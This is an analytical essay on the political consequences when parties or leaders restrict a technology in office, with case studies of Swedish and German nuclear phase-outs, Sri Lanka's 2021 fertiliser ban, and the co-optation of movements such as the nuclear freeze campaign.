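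Much of the political damage probably came from the charge being easier to notice than the rebate. Drivers knew they paid it every time they filled up, and it rose nearly every April. The rebate came first as a credit on a tax return and later as a quarterly bank deposit, and surveys found that many recipients did not know they were getting it. The Conservative campaign exploited this. The government also weakened its case in October 2023 by exempting home heating oil for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces and made the scheme look unfair elsewhere. Carney kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters, which drivers do not see at the pump.

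### Other technologies

People already own cars and boilers and buy petrol every week, so restricting these products costs identifiable households money. The evidence should apply best to similar technologies. A government that took away smartphones, or AI systems that people already relied on at work, could expect a reaction similar to that of Milan's drivers, but from a much larger share of the population, and it would struggle to compensate everyone affected.

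The Milan finding applies less well to technologies that few voters own, such as genetically modified crops. Banning these crops leaves households with nothing to replace, though it may keep prices higher than they would otherwise be. Nuclear power is in between. Closing power stations can raise electricity bills, which everyone sees, but households cannot easily tell how much of their bill comes from the closures. The benefits of a restriction can also be harder to notice. Milan's drivers could breathe the cleaner air, but people may never know that a restriction prevented a disaster.

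None of these four administrations was elected mainly to restrict a technology. Voters who disliked the heating law could weigh it against the coalition's record on pensions or migration, but a single-issue party would have no other record to offset its restrictions. The costs were also small compared with those in Kaczynski's example. Milan's ban covered about one registered vehicle in six. A party that caused mass unemployment should expect a much worse reaction than Sala got.

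## Parties and leaders who governed against a technology: Sweden, Germany and Sri Lanka

Three other governments are closer to the case Kaczynski imagined. Sweden's Centre Party won the prime ministership in 1976 after promising to close all the country's nuclear power stations. The German Greens, who grew out of anti-nuclear protests, joined a federal government in 1998 and negotiated an end to nuclear power. In 2021 Sri Lanka's president banned imports of the fertilisers and pesticides that most of the country's farmers used.

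### Sweden: a prime minister without a majority

In 1970 and 1971 every party in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, supported a plan to build eleven reactors. The Centre Party, a former farmers' party that now favoured small, self-sufficient communities, broke the consensus in the spring of 1973. Public opinion turned soon afterwards. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013) reports that 61 per cent of people with a view wanted more nuclear power in December 1973, while 68 per cent opposed it by January 1975. The Riksdag still approved a programme of thirteen reactors that year.

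Nuclear power cut across the usual left-right division between Swedish parties. The governing Social Democrats and the Conservatives wanted it, as did the Liberals, though less keenly. The Centre Party opposed it, and its main ally on the issue was the Communist Party, but it could realistically govern only with the Conservatives and Liberals.

On 25 August 1976, less than four weeks before the election, the Centre leader Thorbjörn Fälldin announced that Sweden could dismantle all its nuclear plants by 1985. He also said he would never join a government that started a new one. In September he added that Barsebäck 2, a new reactor in southern Sweden, would never receive its fuel. The Social Democrats lost power after 44 years, and Fälldin became prime minister.

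The Centre Party won 24.1 per cent of the vote in the 1976 election, about one point less than in 1973, though Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned electricity company, calls the election a great success for the party. For *The 1976 Election* (1978), Petersson used interviews with about 2,700 voters, half of them before the election and half after. He found that the party had been doing badly until Fälldin raised nuclear power, and then won over voters on the issue from the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives. In a later article, *The Government Crisis in Sweden* (1979), he judged that the party's loss would have been much greater without the issue.

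The party finished about five points above its early spring polls, and the pledge probably added no more than that. Any competent campaign might have won back some of those points without it. The Conservatives and Liberals also helped by saying little about nuclear power before the election, so that Fälldin could take votes from the Social Democrats undisturbed. Petersson lists nuclear power as one of three causes of the change of government, along with resentment of bureaucracy and fear that trade unions would take over private firms.

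Fälldin did not have the votes in parliament to pass a law closing the reactors by 1985. The Social Democrats, Conservatives and Liberals, who did not support his pledge, together held 246 of the 349 seats. He was prime minister because the three non-socialist parties had a majority and agreed about most other things.

Coalition talks took more than two weeks, mainly because of this disagreement, and ended with Fälldin accepting the start of Barsebäck 2. The press and many in his own party called him a traitor, according to Narbrough's *Nuclear power divides Swedish coalition*, a newspaper report from October 1978. In return for this concession, Fälldin got a law in 1977 that required the owners of new reactors to show how they would deal with the radioactive waste before loading any fuel.

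Within half a year of the election, anti-nuclear opinion fell from 58 to 31 per cent among Conservative supporters and from 64 to 35 per cent among Liberals. Holmberg and Hedberg link this to the broken promise, which hurt Fälldin's credibility, and to the Conservative and Liberal leaders, who now argued openly for nuclear power. The second explanation seems more important, because the fall was largest among those two parties' followers. The cause lost this support before anyone had gone without electricity. Kaczynski described only the damage that hardship would do, but Fälldin's first year suggests that diluting a cause in office can also damage it.

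In 1978 the power companies applied to start two more reactors. On 29 September the coalition refused, but said the companies could apply again once they had shown that solid rock could hold the waste. Most people read this as a conditional yes. Centre activists demanded a final stop, and the party was doing badly in the polls. Fälldin asked his coalition partners for a final stop or a referendum, and they refused. He resigned on 5 October, saying that coalition parties must compromise but none should have to "obliterate its soul".

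Leaving office seems to have helped his cause a little. Holmberg and Hedberg find that anti-nuclear opinion began to recover, especially among Centre supporters. But it did not help with policy at first, because the three pro-nuclear parties soon agreed to run twelve reactors. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A week later Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, called for a referendum. The Liberal prime minister accepted within hours, although the Liberals and Conservatives had let a government fall six months earlier to avoid one. According to Petersson, Palme was responding to growing resistance among his own members and to the prospect of another difficult election.

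In the September 1979 election, the Centre Party fell 6 points to 18.1 per cent, losing a quarter of its voters. This was far more than the average loss from governing, which Nannestad and Paldam put at about 2¼ points. But the three parties of the original coalition together fell only from 50.8 to 49.0 per cent, slightly less than the average loss. Voters had mostly moved from one of the three parties to another.

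These voters may not have been punishing Fälldin for breaking his promise. Svegfors, in *Riksdagsvalet 1979*, an analysis from the Conservative side, notes that the Conservatives gained almost exactly what the Centre Party lost, even in its strongholds. The Conservatives were the most pro-nuclear party in Sweden, so voters who thought Fälldin had been too soft on reactors had little reason to choose them. Svegfors suggests that some voters back whichever non-socialist party looks strongest, and that some traditional Centre voters had begun to doubt their party's policies. The government had also presided over the country's worst economic crisis in decades. The nuclear compromises probably hurt the Centre Party, but it is unclear how much of its 6-point loss they explain.

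The non-socialist parties kept their majority by one seat, and Fälldin became prime minister again. Holmberg (2022), in *Ständigt denna kärnkraft*, thinks the nuclear issue helped decide this election as well as the one in 1976.

### The referendum and afterwards

In the referendum of 23 March 1980, Swedish voters chose among three alternatives, all of which promised an eventual end to nuclear power. Under Alternatives 1 and 2, Sweden would complete twelve reactors and then phase them out as fast as jobs and welfare allowed. Alternative 2, which the Social Democrats and Liberals supported, added energy conservation and public ownership of the plants. Under Alternative 3, which the Centre Party and the Communists supported, Sweden would stop further expansion and close its six operating reactors within ten years. A government committee had estimated that a phase-out would cost 75 billion kronor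 over twenty years.

Alternative 1 received 18.9 per cent of the vote, alternative 2 received 39.1 and alternative 3 received 38.7, with the remaining ballots blank. Alternative 2 let people vote both for the reactors and against nuclear power, and Holmberg and Hedberg say the Social Democrats intended this. The party had many anti-nuclear supporters and did not want to lose them. The result was six more reactors for the industry and a promise to phase out nuclear power in the distant future.

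Fälldin still wore his "No, thank you" badge on television after the vote. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* quotes him as saying that his conscience was "not the decisive factor" and that he would carry out the voters' will. The Riksdag set 2010 as the final year for nuclear power. Fälldin had promised that Sweden would have no reactors by 1985, but the last two of its twelve started up that year.

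Later governments gave up the promise in stages. In 1988 the Riksdag set dates for closing the first two reactors, and the responsible minister called the decision "irrevocable". Sweden had abandoned that decision by 1991, and it abandoned the 2010 deadline in 1997. The Riksdag did close the two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. During those years support for a phase-out fell from 57 to 33 per cent.

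This looks worse for the movement than Wlezien's thermostat model would predict. The survey asked what people wanted in the long run, so it recorded a fall in the level of restriction they preferred, not only in their demand for more. The closures may have contributed by making the drawbacks of a phase-out real. Holmberg had warned in 1991 that it is easier to oppose something in the abstract and in the distant future. But most Swedes had opposed both closures beforehand, and memories of the 1986 Chernobyl accident were fading, so the closures may have had little to do with the fall.

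The Centre Party itself accepted new reactors in 2009, and parliament allowed them the following year. In 2016 most of the large parties agreed to aim for fully renewable electricity by 2040, but the Christian Democrats and Conservatives abandoned that goal in 2019. The share of Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power in the long run rose from 26 per cent in 2017 to 54 per cent in 2022. Holmberg (2023), in *Ännu ett kärnkraftsval*, attributes the rise to a campaign by those two parties and believes the issue helped remove the Social Democrats, who opposed nuclear power, from office in 2022. The Social Democrats had earlier lost office partly because they supported it.

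The next government lifted the ten-reactor limit, and in 2025 the Riksdag approved state loans and price guarantees for building more. Six reactors are still running. Fälldin's most durable achievement was probably his waste law. It led the power companies to set up a joint project on storage, and work on a permanent repository in the bedrock at Forsmark began in 2025. The law was a mixed success for Fälldin, who wanted no new reactors, because it also gave the companies a way to get them approved.

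Fälldin's government gave up almost all of its programme and lost some credibility by doing so. Its record therefore does not show what happens when a party carries out its programme and voters feel the effects.

### Germany: a slow timetable

The German Greens entered government in 1998 with 6.7 per cent of the vote, as junior partner to the Social Democrats. Unlike Fälldin's coalition partners, the Social Democrats also wanted to phase out nuclear power, but the two parties disagreed about how quickly. A Green party conference in 1986, after Chernobyl, had voted to end nuclear power immediately. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted the power companies to consent, so that the state would not have to compensate them.

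The German government and the nuclear companies reached a deal in June 2000, and it became law in 2002. It gave each reactor an allowance of electricity that it could still produce, based on a total life of about 32 years. When the allowance ran out, the reactor lost its right to operate. Companies could transfer allowances between plants, usually from an older one to a newer one. The allowances totaled about 2,620 terawatt-hours from the start of 2000. The reactors were producing roughly 170 terawatt-hours a year, enough for about fifteen years at full output, and for longer once the older plants had closed. Most people expected the last closure in the early 2020s.

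The companies promised not to sue, and the government promised not to obstruct the plants in the meantime. The law also banned new reactors, but no company had started building one since 1982, so the ban had little effect.

Many anti-nuclear activists considered the deal far too generous, and it caused bitter arguments within the party. Voters had little reason to mind the phase-out, because only two fairly small reactors closed while the coalition was in office, in 2003 and 2005. The Greens' election results do not suggest that the phase-out hurt them. Their share of the vote rose to 8.6 per cent in 2002 and fell to 8.1 per cent in 2005, when the coalition lost its majority after a term dominated by unemployment and welfare cuts.

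In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the lives of Germany's seventeen operating reactors by an average of twelve years, with eight extra years for the older plants and fourteen for the newer ones. The plants' owners had good reason to welcome the change. If nothing else had happened, the Greens' law would have ended up much like Sweden's promise to phase out nuclear power by 2010.

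Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid, initially for three months. Later that month the Greens won 24 per cent of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, a state that Christian Democrats had governed for 58 years, and went on to lead its government. On 30 June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. The final date was close to the one the Greens had negotiated.

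The accident probably contributed more to this than the Greens did, because it changed the mind of a government that had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier. But the 2002 law made the decision easier. The civil service had a working phase-out to return to, power companies had spent most of a decade planning for one, and Merkel's party didn't have to invent the policy. Without the Greens' term in office, she might have closed the oldest plants and left the rest for later.

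The reversal was more expensive than the original deal. The companies had accepted the first phase-out, but several sued over the second. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state owed them compensation for some of their lost allowances and for investments made after the extension. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

By the time the last plants were due to close, the Greens were in government again and Russia had cut off most of Germany's gas. Habeck, the economy minister, wanted to hold two of the three remaining reactors in reserve. The Free Democrats wanted to run all three for longer. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by letting all three run until 15 April 2023, when they closed. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that week, 59 per cent of Germans said the closure was wrong and 34 per cent said it was right.

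The Greens closed Germany's last nuclear plants when doing so was unpopular, but any effect of the closures on their 2025 election result is as hard to detect as that of the heating law.

One reason may be that the greatest harm was hard to see. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha modelled the reactor closures after 2011 and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. They attributed most of the cost to deaths from air pollution. People who fall ill from coal smoke cannot trace their illness to a decision about reactors, so they cannot punish the party responsible. This was lucky for the Greens, but it does not justify the policy.

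Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake, but his coalition with the Social Democrats has not reversed it. A reversal would be difficult anyway because the owners are dismantling the plants. In October 2025 they demolished the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. This lock-in favours the movement. The Greens hold 85 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag and sit in seven state governments, including Baden-Württemberg's, which they still lead.

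The Greens compromised on the speed of their programme but not on its aim, and they were not discredited at the polls. Their cause has still suffered some damage, as supporters of nuclear power in other countries now use Germany as their favourite warning, particularly because it closed reactors while still burning coal.

### Sri Lanka: a ban in the middle of a debt crisis

Gotabaya Rajapaksa, a former defence secretary, won Sri Lanka's presidency in November 2019 with 52 per cent of the vote. His manifesto promised to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In late April 2021 he announced that the change would be immediate, and in May the government banned imports of chemical fertilisers, pesticides and weedkillers.

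Rajapaksa's stated reason was health, especially a form of kidney disease common among farmers in the dry north of the island. The government was also running out of foreign currency. It spent several hundred million dollars a year on fertiliser imports and sold the fertiliser to rice farmers at a fraction of the price. A ban would save foreign currency and end the spending on the subsidy.

About nine in ten farmers in Sri Lanka used chemical fertiliser. When the Colombo think tank Verité Research surveyed farmers in July 2021, nearly two-thirds supported a move to organic farming, but most of those said they would need more than a year. The country could not produce or import enough organic fertiliser in time. A shipment from China failed tests for harmful bacteria, and Sri Lanka refused to accept it but later paid the supplier for it.

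Farmers began protesting within months. The government let tea growers import fertiliser in October and lifted the general ban on 24 November, about seven months after announcing it. By then many rice farmers had planted their main crop. That harvest, in early 2022, was well over a third smaller than the previous year's. Production of tea, which earns more foreign currency than any other crop, fell by about 16 per cent in 2022. In January 2022 the government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation.

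Even these losses were not all due to the ban. When imports became legal again, world fertiliser prices were very high, the subsidy had gone, and importers struggled to get dollars. The second rice crop of 2022 was also poor, although farmers planted it after the ban had ended.

The debt crisis had started earlier and was much larger. Rajapaksa cut taxes sharply in late 2019, and the pandemic then stopped most tourism. Credit agencies downgraded the country, and it could no longer borrow abroad. Its foreign reserves fell from $7.6 billion at the end of 2019 to about $3.1 billion two years later, while the central bank spent dollars defending a fixed exchange rate. The bank let the rupee fall in March 2022, and in April the government stopped paying its foreign debts. People queued for days for fuel and went without electricity for up to thirteen hours a day.

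By a rough calculation, the lost tea exports and additional rice imports probably cost Sri Lanka around half a billion dollars in 2022, when it had about $7 billion of foreign debt payments due. The ban made the shortage of dollars worse, but the country would almost certainly have defaulted even without the ban. The shortage was also part of the reason for the ban, so treating the ban as the original cause of the crisis would be misleading.

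Mass protests began in Colombo at the end of March 2022, mainly over fuel, power cuts and prices. In April Rajapaksa admitted two mistakes, banning fertiliser and going too late to the International Monetary Fund for help. Protesters occupied his official residence on 9 July, and he fled the country and resigned within the week. His party, which had won 145 of the 225 seats in parliament in 2020, won three in 2024.

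The ban probably contributed more to Rajapaksa's fall than its financial cost alone would suggest. Rice farmers in the Sinhalese countryside were among his most loyal supporters, and the ban turned many of them against him months before the worst shortages reached the cities. It also raised food prices when people could least afford it. But Sri Lanka had run out of fuel, medicine and credit, so he would have been in serious trouble even with a full harvest. No election took place while the ban was in force, so its effect can't be estimated from voting results.

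Sri Lanka is the only one of the three cases in which the hardship Kaczynski predicted happened. It came within a year, affected most of the population, and was obviously Rajapaksa's responsibility. But Rajapaksa did not lead a movement. No organic farming party had spent years persuading voters to accept the change, and he had no experienced organisation that might have told him how long it would take. A movement party might have been more careful, or it might have been more reluctant to admit that the policy had failed.

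The ban's harm to the cause is easier to establish than its harm to the president. Opponents of limits on farm chemicals in Europe and elsewhere have since used Sri Lanka as an example, often without mentioning the country's debt. The government even dropped an older restriction in August 2022, when it again allowed imports of the weedkiller glyphosate. This supports the best reply on Kaczynski's behalf, that a failure in office can become the standard argument against a cause, but only for a ban introduced with almost no preparation. If Rajapaksa had kept to the ten-year timetable in his manifesto, he could have seen the first harvests and changed course before the damage spread.

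Kaczynski would not have accepted the two nuclear cases as tests of his argument. Sweden and Germany remained industrial countries with growing economies, and replacing a reactor with a coal plant does nothing to weaken the industrial system. The cases are better evidence about parties with a narrow aim, and for them the German result is encouraging. But that result depended on a partner that shared the aim, companies that agreed to the terms, other sources of electricity, and an accident that nobody could have planned.

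| | Sweden | Germany | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No new reactors, and all closed by 1985 | An end to nuclear power, immediately in the Greens' earlier policy | Organic farming within ten years |
| What the government enacted | A waste law in 1977, then twelve reactors and a 2010 deadline after the referendum | Output limits for each reactor in 2002. A later government set 2022 as the end date | An immediate ban on imported farm chemicals in 2021, lifted after about seven months |
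| Who felt the cost | Hardly anyone while Fälldin governed | Power companies, taxpayers, electricity users and people exposed to coal smoke | Farmers first, then most households through food prices |
| Electoral result | Centre Party down 6 points in 1979, but Fälldin returned as prime minister | Greens up in 2002, slightly down in 2005, and down about 3 points in 2025 | No election during the ban. The president resigned in 2022 and his party collapsed in 2024 |
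| What survived | The duty to deal with waste, but not the phase-out | The phase-out | Almost nothing |
| Verdict | Diluted its programme and lost some credibility by doing so | Diluted the pace and escaped discredit at the polls | Did not dilute the ban until it failed. The ban was discredited, but debt did more to bring down the president |

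## How holding office changes the movement that wins it

The Centre activists who called Fälldin a traitor were complaining that office had changed him. This differs from the discredit argument, which is about how voters treat a party in office. A movement that gets close to government can change in at least three ways. Its leaders' interests can drift away from those of its members. Officials can co-opt it by bringing it into an institution, where its demands weaken more than the institution changes. Or it can demobilise, because supporters stop campaigning once they believe their side has won.

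In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels described how party leaders drift away from their members. He studied his former party, the German Social Democrats, because a party that preached equality should have been the least likely to fall under the control of a few people. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in meetings, so it employs officials and sends deputies to parliament. They learn to draft laws, edit the newspapers and manage the money, and eventually the members cannot easily replace them. Most members stay away from meetings and are grateful that somebody else goes. The leaders depend on the party for their income and standing, so they become reluctant to risk it in a confrontation with the state. The Social Democrats had never governed Germany when Michels wrote, so this drift does not require holding office. But office adds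 to it by giving leaders ministerial salaries, confidential briefings and advice from civil servants who know more than the delegates at any party conference.

The classic account of co-optation is Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in the American South. Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation: sharing power, and sharing only the responsibility for it. The Authority shared power with the region's established farm interests by letting agricultural colleges allied with them run its farm programme. In return it got political protection, but it had to give up some of its policies on public land. It shared only responsibility with ordinary farmers. They sat on local committees that helped run fertiliser demonstrations and made the programme look democratic, but they decided very little. The main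 danger for a movement is ending up like the committees, because it would take some of the blame for decisions it had not made.

### The German Greens' rules against leaders

The West German Greens entered the Bundestag in 1983 with 5.6 per cent of the vote. Petra Kelly, one of their founders, called them the "anti-party party", according to DW's *Germany's Green party*, and their rules guarded against the entrenched leadership that Michels described. Deputies had to give up their seats halfway through the four-year term to successors, who worked alongside them until then. Deputies could not also hold a post on the party's executive, and they kept only about a skilled worker's wage from their pay.

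Rotation caused trouble almost immediately. Jürgen Trittin was due to join a state parliament this way, but he recalls in *And Goodbye!* that the Christian Democrats blocked the move and he got his seat only in 1985, after a court ruling. Most of the Greens' Bundestag deputies stepped down that year, but Kelly refused. Deputies left just as they had learned how the committees worked, and some of their successors resented having spent two years as assistants. The party ended mid-term rotation before the 1987 election and all rotation by the early 1990s. Trittin went on to sit in the Bundestag for 25 years and, as environment minister, negotiated the nuclear phase-out.

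The ban on holding party office and a parliamentary seat at the same time lasted longer. Both party leaders, Claudia Roth and Fritz Kuhn, had to step down in 2002 because they had just entered the Bundestag and narrowly failed to persuade enough delegates to relax the rule. The next year members voted to let up to a third of the executive sit in parliament. In 2018 the party changed the rules again so that Habeck could stay on as a state minister for his first months as co-leader.

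Michels would have expected leaders to get rid of rules that threatened their careers, but the rules also put a small party at a disadvantage against ministries full of experts. After the western Greens fell below the 5 per cent threshold in December 1990 and lost all their seats, many ordinary members wanted a more professional party.

The argument over rules was part of a larger conflict between fundamentalists, or Fundis, and realists, or Realos, which brought the party close to collapse more than once, according to the Duitsland Instituut. The Fundis, among them Jutta Ditfurth, thought that the party drew its strength from protest movements and that parliament was useful mainly as a platform. They argued that in a coalition with the Social Democrats, the Greens would share responsibility for running an industrial state they wanted to transform, and their supporters would expect less after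 each compromise. The Realos, whose best-known figure was Joschka Fischer, answered that the Social Democrats would keep approving roads and reactors even if the Greens stayed out of government. They also argued that people had voted Green to get something done and would stop if nothing happened.

Both Fundis and Realos could use Hesse as evidence for their position. Fischer became the state's environment minister in December 1985, the first Green minister in Germany. Fourteen months later the Greens said they would leave the coalition if a plutonium plant at Hanau got its licence, and the Social Democratic premier, Holger Börner, dismissed Fischer. Fundis could point out that a Green minister had been unable to stop the plant. In the election that followed, the Greens' vote rose from 5.9 to 9.4 per cent, which Realos could cite in their favour, but the Social Democrats lost ground and the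 right took over the state.

The party had already changed by the time it joined the federal government in 1998, because Ditfurth and many other Fundis had left in 1991. Its 1998 manifesto still opposed "military peace enforcement and combat missions". Jachnow complains in *What's Become of the German Greens* that within months the party had signed a coalition agreement that put NATO first. Before he took office, Fischer had heard about the Clinton administration's plans for Yugoslavia on a visit to Washington. Party members did not know what he knew, which is the kind of advantage Michels had in mind. As foreign minister, Fischer supported the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999.

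The German Greens debated the Kosovo war in public at a party conference in May 1999, where somebody hit Joschka Fischer, the Green foreign minister, with a bag of paint. The delegates backed the leadership by 444 votes to 318. The leaders had moved far from the founders' positions, but most of the active members had moved with them. The party's factions may also have helped to keep the leaders accountable. In the 1950s, Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman looked for an exception to Robert Michels's theory that organisations end up ruled by a small group of leaders. They found one in an American printers' union where two permanent parties regularly replaced each other in office. A movement worried about its leaders might do better to tolerate an organised opposition than to bar experienced people from office.

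### Going home after a victory

A movement can demobilise even if its leaders have not changed. To study this in the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas collected 5,398 surveys of demonstrators for *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). The surveys covered 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Heaney and Rojas asked about party loyalties, reasons for attending and attitudes to the war, and interviewed 40 movement leaders. The Democrats had won Congress shortly before the surveys began, and Barack Obama won the presidency in November 2008.

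Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan, but Democrats' share of antiwar demonstrators still fell from 37 per cent in January 2009 to 19 per cent in November, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). The share who supported third parties rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Hostility to Republicans had made Democrats more likely to attend, and after January 2009 the president was no longer a Republican.

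The crowds also shrank. The Wall Street Journal's report of the study, quoted by Econlib (2011), says that more than 100,000 people attended the largest protest, in January 2007, but that protests in October 2009 drew only hundreds. It puts the Democratic share at about half at the start of the study and about a fifth at the end. If a typical protest in late 2009 drew 500 people, the number of Democrats fell from about 50,000 to 100, and everyone else from about 50,000 to 400. Comparing a national rally with ordinary protests exaggerates both falls, but Democrats leaving cannot fully explain the decline, because nearly everyone else left too.

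Heaney and Rojas argue that the departure of Democrats broke up the antiwar movement's largest coalition, which had been able to stage events that other people wanted to attend, and left smaller, more radical groups to organise on their own. That is plausible, though the recession and falling American casualties in Iraq must also have kept some people at home. In *Party in the Street* (2015), a later book based on more than 10,000 surveys, Heaney and Rojas conclude that the Democrats' electoral success did more to end the movement than changes in foreign policy did.

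Ties to a party can also help a movement grow, as the antiwar movement's did under George W. Bush. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* points out that the Tea Party, which was closer to a major party than the antiwar movement, achieved more with fewer people. A movement can expect the greatest losses when most of its supporters belong to one party and that party wins. Opponents of a technology often come from both left and right, which may protect them from these losses if they don't let one party adopt the cause.

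Supporters may also come back. German anti-nuclear protests were smaller while the Greens governed, and in 2001 Trittin discouraged party members from blockading a shipment of nuclear waste. When Merkel's government planned to extend the reactors' lives in 2010, well over 100,000 people formed a human chain between two nuclear power stations. But the movement had kept its local groups going, which the American antiwar movement largely failed to do.

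### The nuclear freeze, 1980–84

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze never held office, but it came close enough to a major party to face similar problems. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union for a mutual, verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed the idea in December 1979 to peace groups, many of which already wanted the United States to stop by itself. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that the great majority of Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. Her plan for 1980 to 1984 was to win over peace groups, then major interest groups and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics only at the end.

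Activists in western Massachusetts put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan also voted for the freeze. In June 1982 almost a million people marched in New York. That autumn the question was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the local votes. Polls in 1983 found 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against.

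These votes were not binding, and politicians could support the freeze at little political risk. In 1982 Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution, endorsed by Reagan, for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. It would have let the United States continue its build-up until the Soviet Union agreed to cuts. The House of Representatives rejected the campaign's version by two votes that August. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after opponents added an amendment that would cancel the freeze if reductions did not follow in time. About three weeks later the House voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Since the House has 435 members, at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

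The Republican majority in the Senate defeated the nuclear freeze resolution, and the campaign shifted its attention to the 1984 election. Activists set up a committee to elect candidates who favoured the freeze, and the Democrats included the freeze in their platform. But the economy decided the election, and Reagan won 49 states. Press coverage had already dropped off after 1983. The organisation shrank and in 1987 merged with an older disarmament group.

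White House staff had been trying to weaken the campaign since 1982. In a memo Maar found in the Reagan library, the official James Cicconi warned that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". The administration had already borrowed from European protesters. Its "zero option" of November 1981 offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to History News Network, the State Department official Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from her movement's banners.

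### Was the freeze absorbed?

David Meyer argued in the early 1990s that American institutions ended the nuclear freeze movement by absorbing it. Members of Congress adopted a vaguer version of its demand, the campaign's organisations turned to lobbying and election campaigns, and renewed arms talks made protest seem less urgent. Meyer still considered the movement important, and in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (Politics Outdoors, 2012) he called the New York march a watershed. The Foreign Policy Association's retrospective likewise holds that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that people lost sight of the freeze itself. It suggests that a global freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from getting the bomb, but the campaign was asking only the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals.

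Wittner thinks the campaign largely succeeded. Reagan, who had opposed every previous arms control agreement, began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, met Western peace activists and credited antiwar groups with influencing his thinking. The two countries agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, and large cuts in long-range weapons followed. When Wittner presented this thesis at the Wilson Center, a retired arms control negotiator and a former government historian broadly accepted it but disagreed with him on important points.

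Wittner's claim that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s goes too far, since the United States went on deploying Trident missiles. Some historians also credit Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, which predated the freeze campaign. The main agreements came after the movement had faded, and with a Soviet leader who badly needed to spend less on arms. Still, Reagan's remark to his secretary of state is good evidence that protest was on his mind. The movement probably made him readier to negotiate, and Gorbachev would probably have achieved less with a less willing president.

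Meyer and Wittner can both be largely right because they describe different parts of the state. Congress took up the freeze but gave the campaign very little in return. The president resisted the demand but changed his rhetoric and later his policies. By Gamson's measures, the campaign gained acceptance quickly, while any new advantages came later and in a form it had not asked for. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads, and then fell well below the level at which a freeze would have held it.

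### When the state needs what the movement wants

*Green States and Social Movements* (Dryzek, Downes and colleagues, 2003) compares environmentalism in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway, and tries to identify when a movement benefits from entering the state. It starts from the idea that every state has a few tasks it cannot neglect, called imperatives: keeping order, holding its own against other states, raising revenue, maintaining economic growth and keeping enough public consent to govern. In an earlier article, Dryzek gave two conditions for a group to benefit from inclusion. The group must be able to connect its main concern to one of these imperatives, and its entry must leave enough organised activity outside the state. A group that enters without meeting these conditions gets little more than a symbolic place.

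This helps explain why the United States led the world in environmental law in the early 1970s and later fell behind. *Political strategies of American environmentalism* (Schlosberg and Dryzek, 2002) also examines this change. In 1970 President Nixon faced mass unrest over Vietnam, and clean air was a fairly easy way to win back some public consent. Once the unrest faded, environmental groups still had access to officials but had much less to offer them. German environmentalists were shut out of government for years, so they had strong independent organisations by the time they entered it. By then they could also argue that cleaner industry would be good for growth. Dryzek and colleagues thought a thoroughly green state was most likely to emerge in Germany and least likely in the United States.

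Access has drawbacks even for groups that benefit from it. *The Perils of Political Inclusion*, a chapter by Hunold, Schlosberg and colleagues in the same book, describes environmental groups acquiring large staffs, internal hierarchies and professional fundraisers, and moderating their demands, all of which fits Michels's account of how organisations change.

The theory is useful, but it can become circular if a demand's success is the only evidence that the state needed it. It also implies poor prospects for any movement whose demand would slow economic growth. Such a movement would have to tie its demand to public consent or national security, or stay outside government until circumstances changed. The nuclear freeze conflicted directly with military competition while the Soviet Union was still building up its forces, and arms control became much easier once both the American and Soviet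 governments wanted to spend less.

### Signs of compromise and of co-optation

A movement in the middle of negotiations cannot wait thirty years for historians to decide whether it was co-opted. Activists who denounced the German nuclear deal in 2000 had reasonable grounds, because nobody could yet know that it would survive a hostile government in any form. Some signs are visible at the time, though none of them is conclusive:

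- A compromise commits somebody to do something by a date or up to a limit. The German law capped what each reactor could produce, while the House resolution left Reagan free to ignore it.
- The movement's representatives can stop or change a decision. Fälldin's government refused to let two reactors start in 1978, at least for a time. Selznick's farmers could only help to carry out what the Authority had decided.
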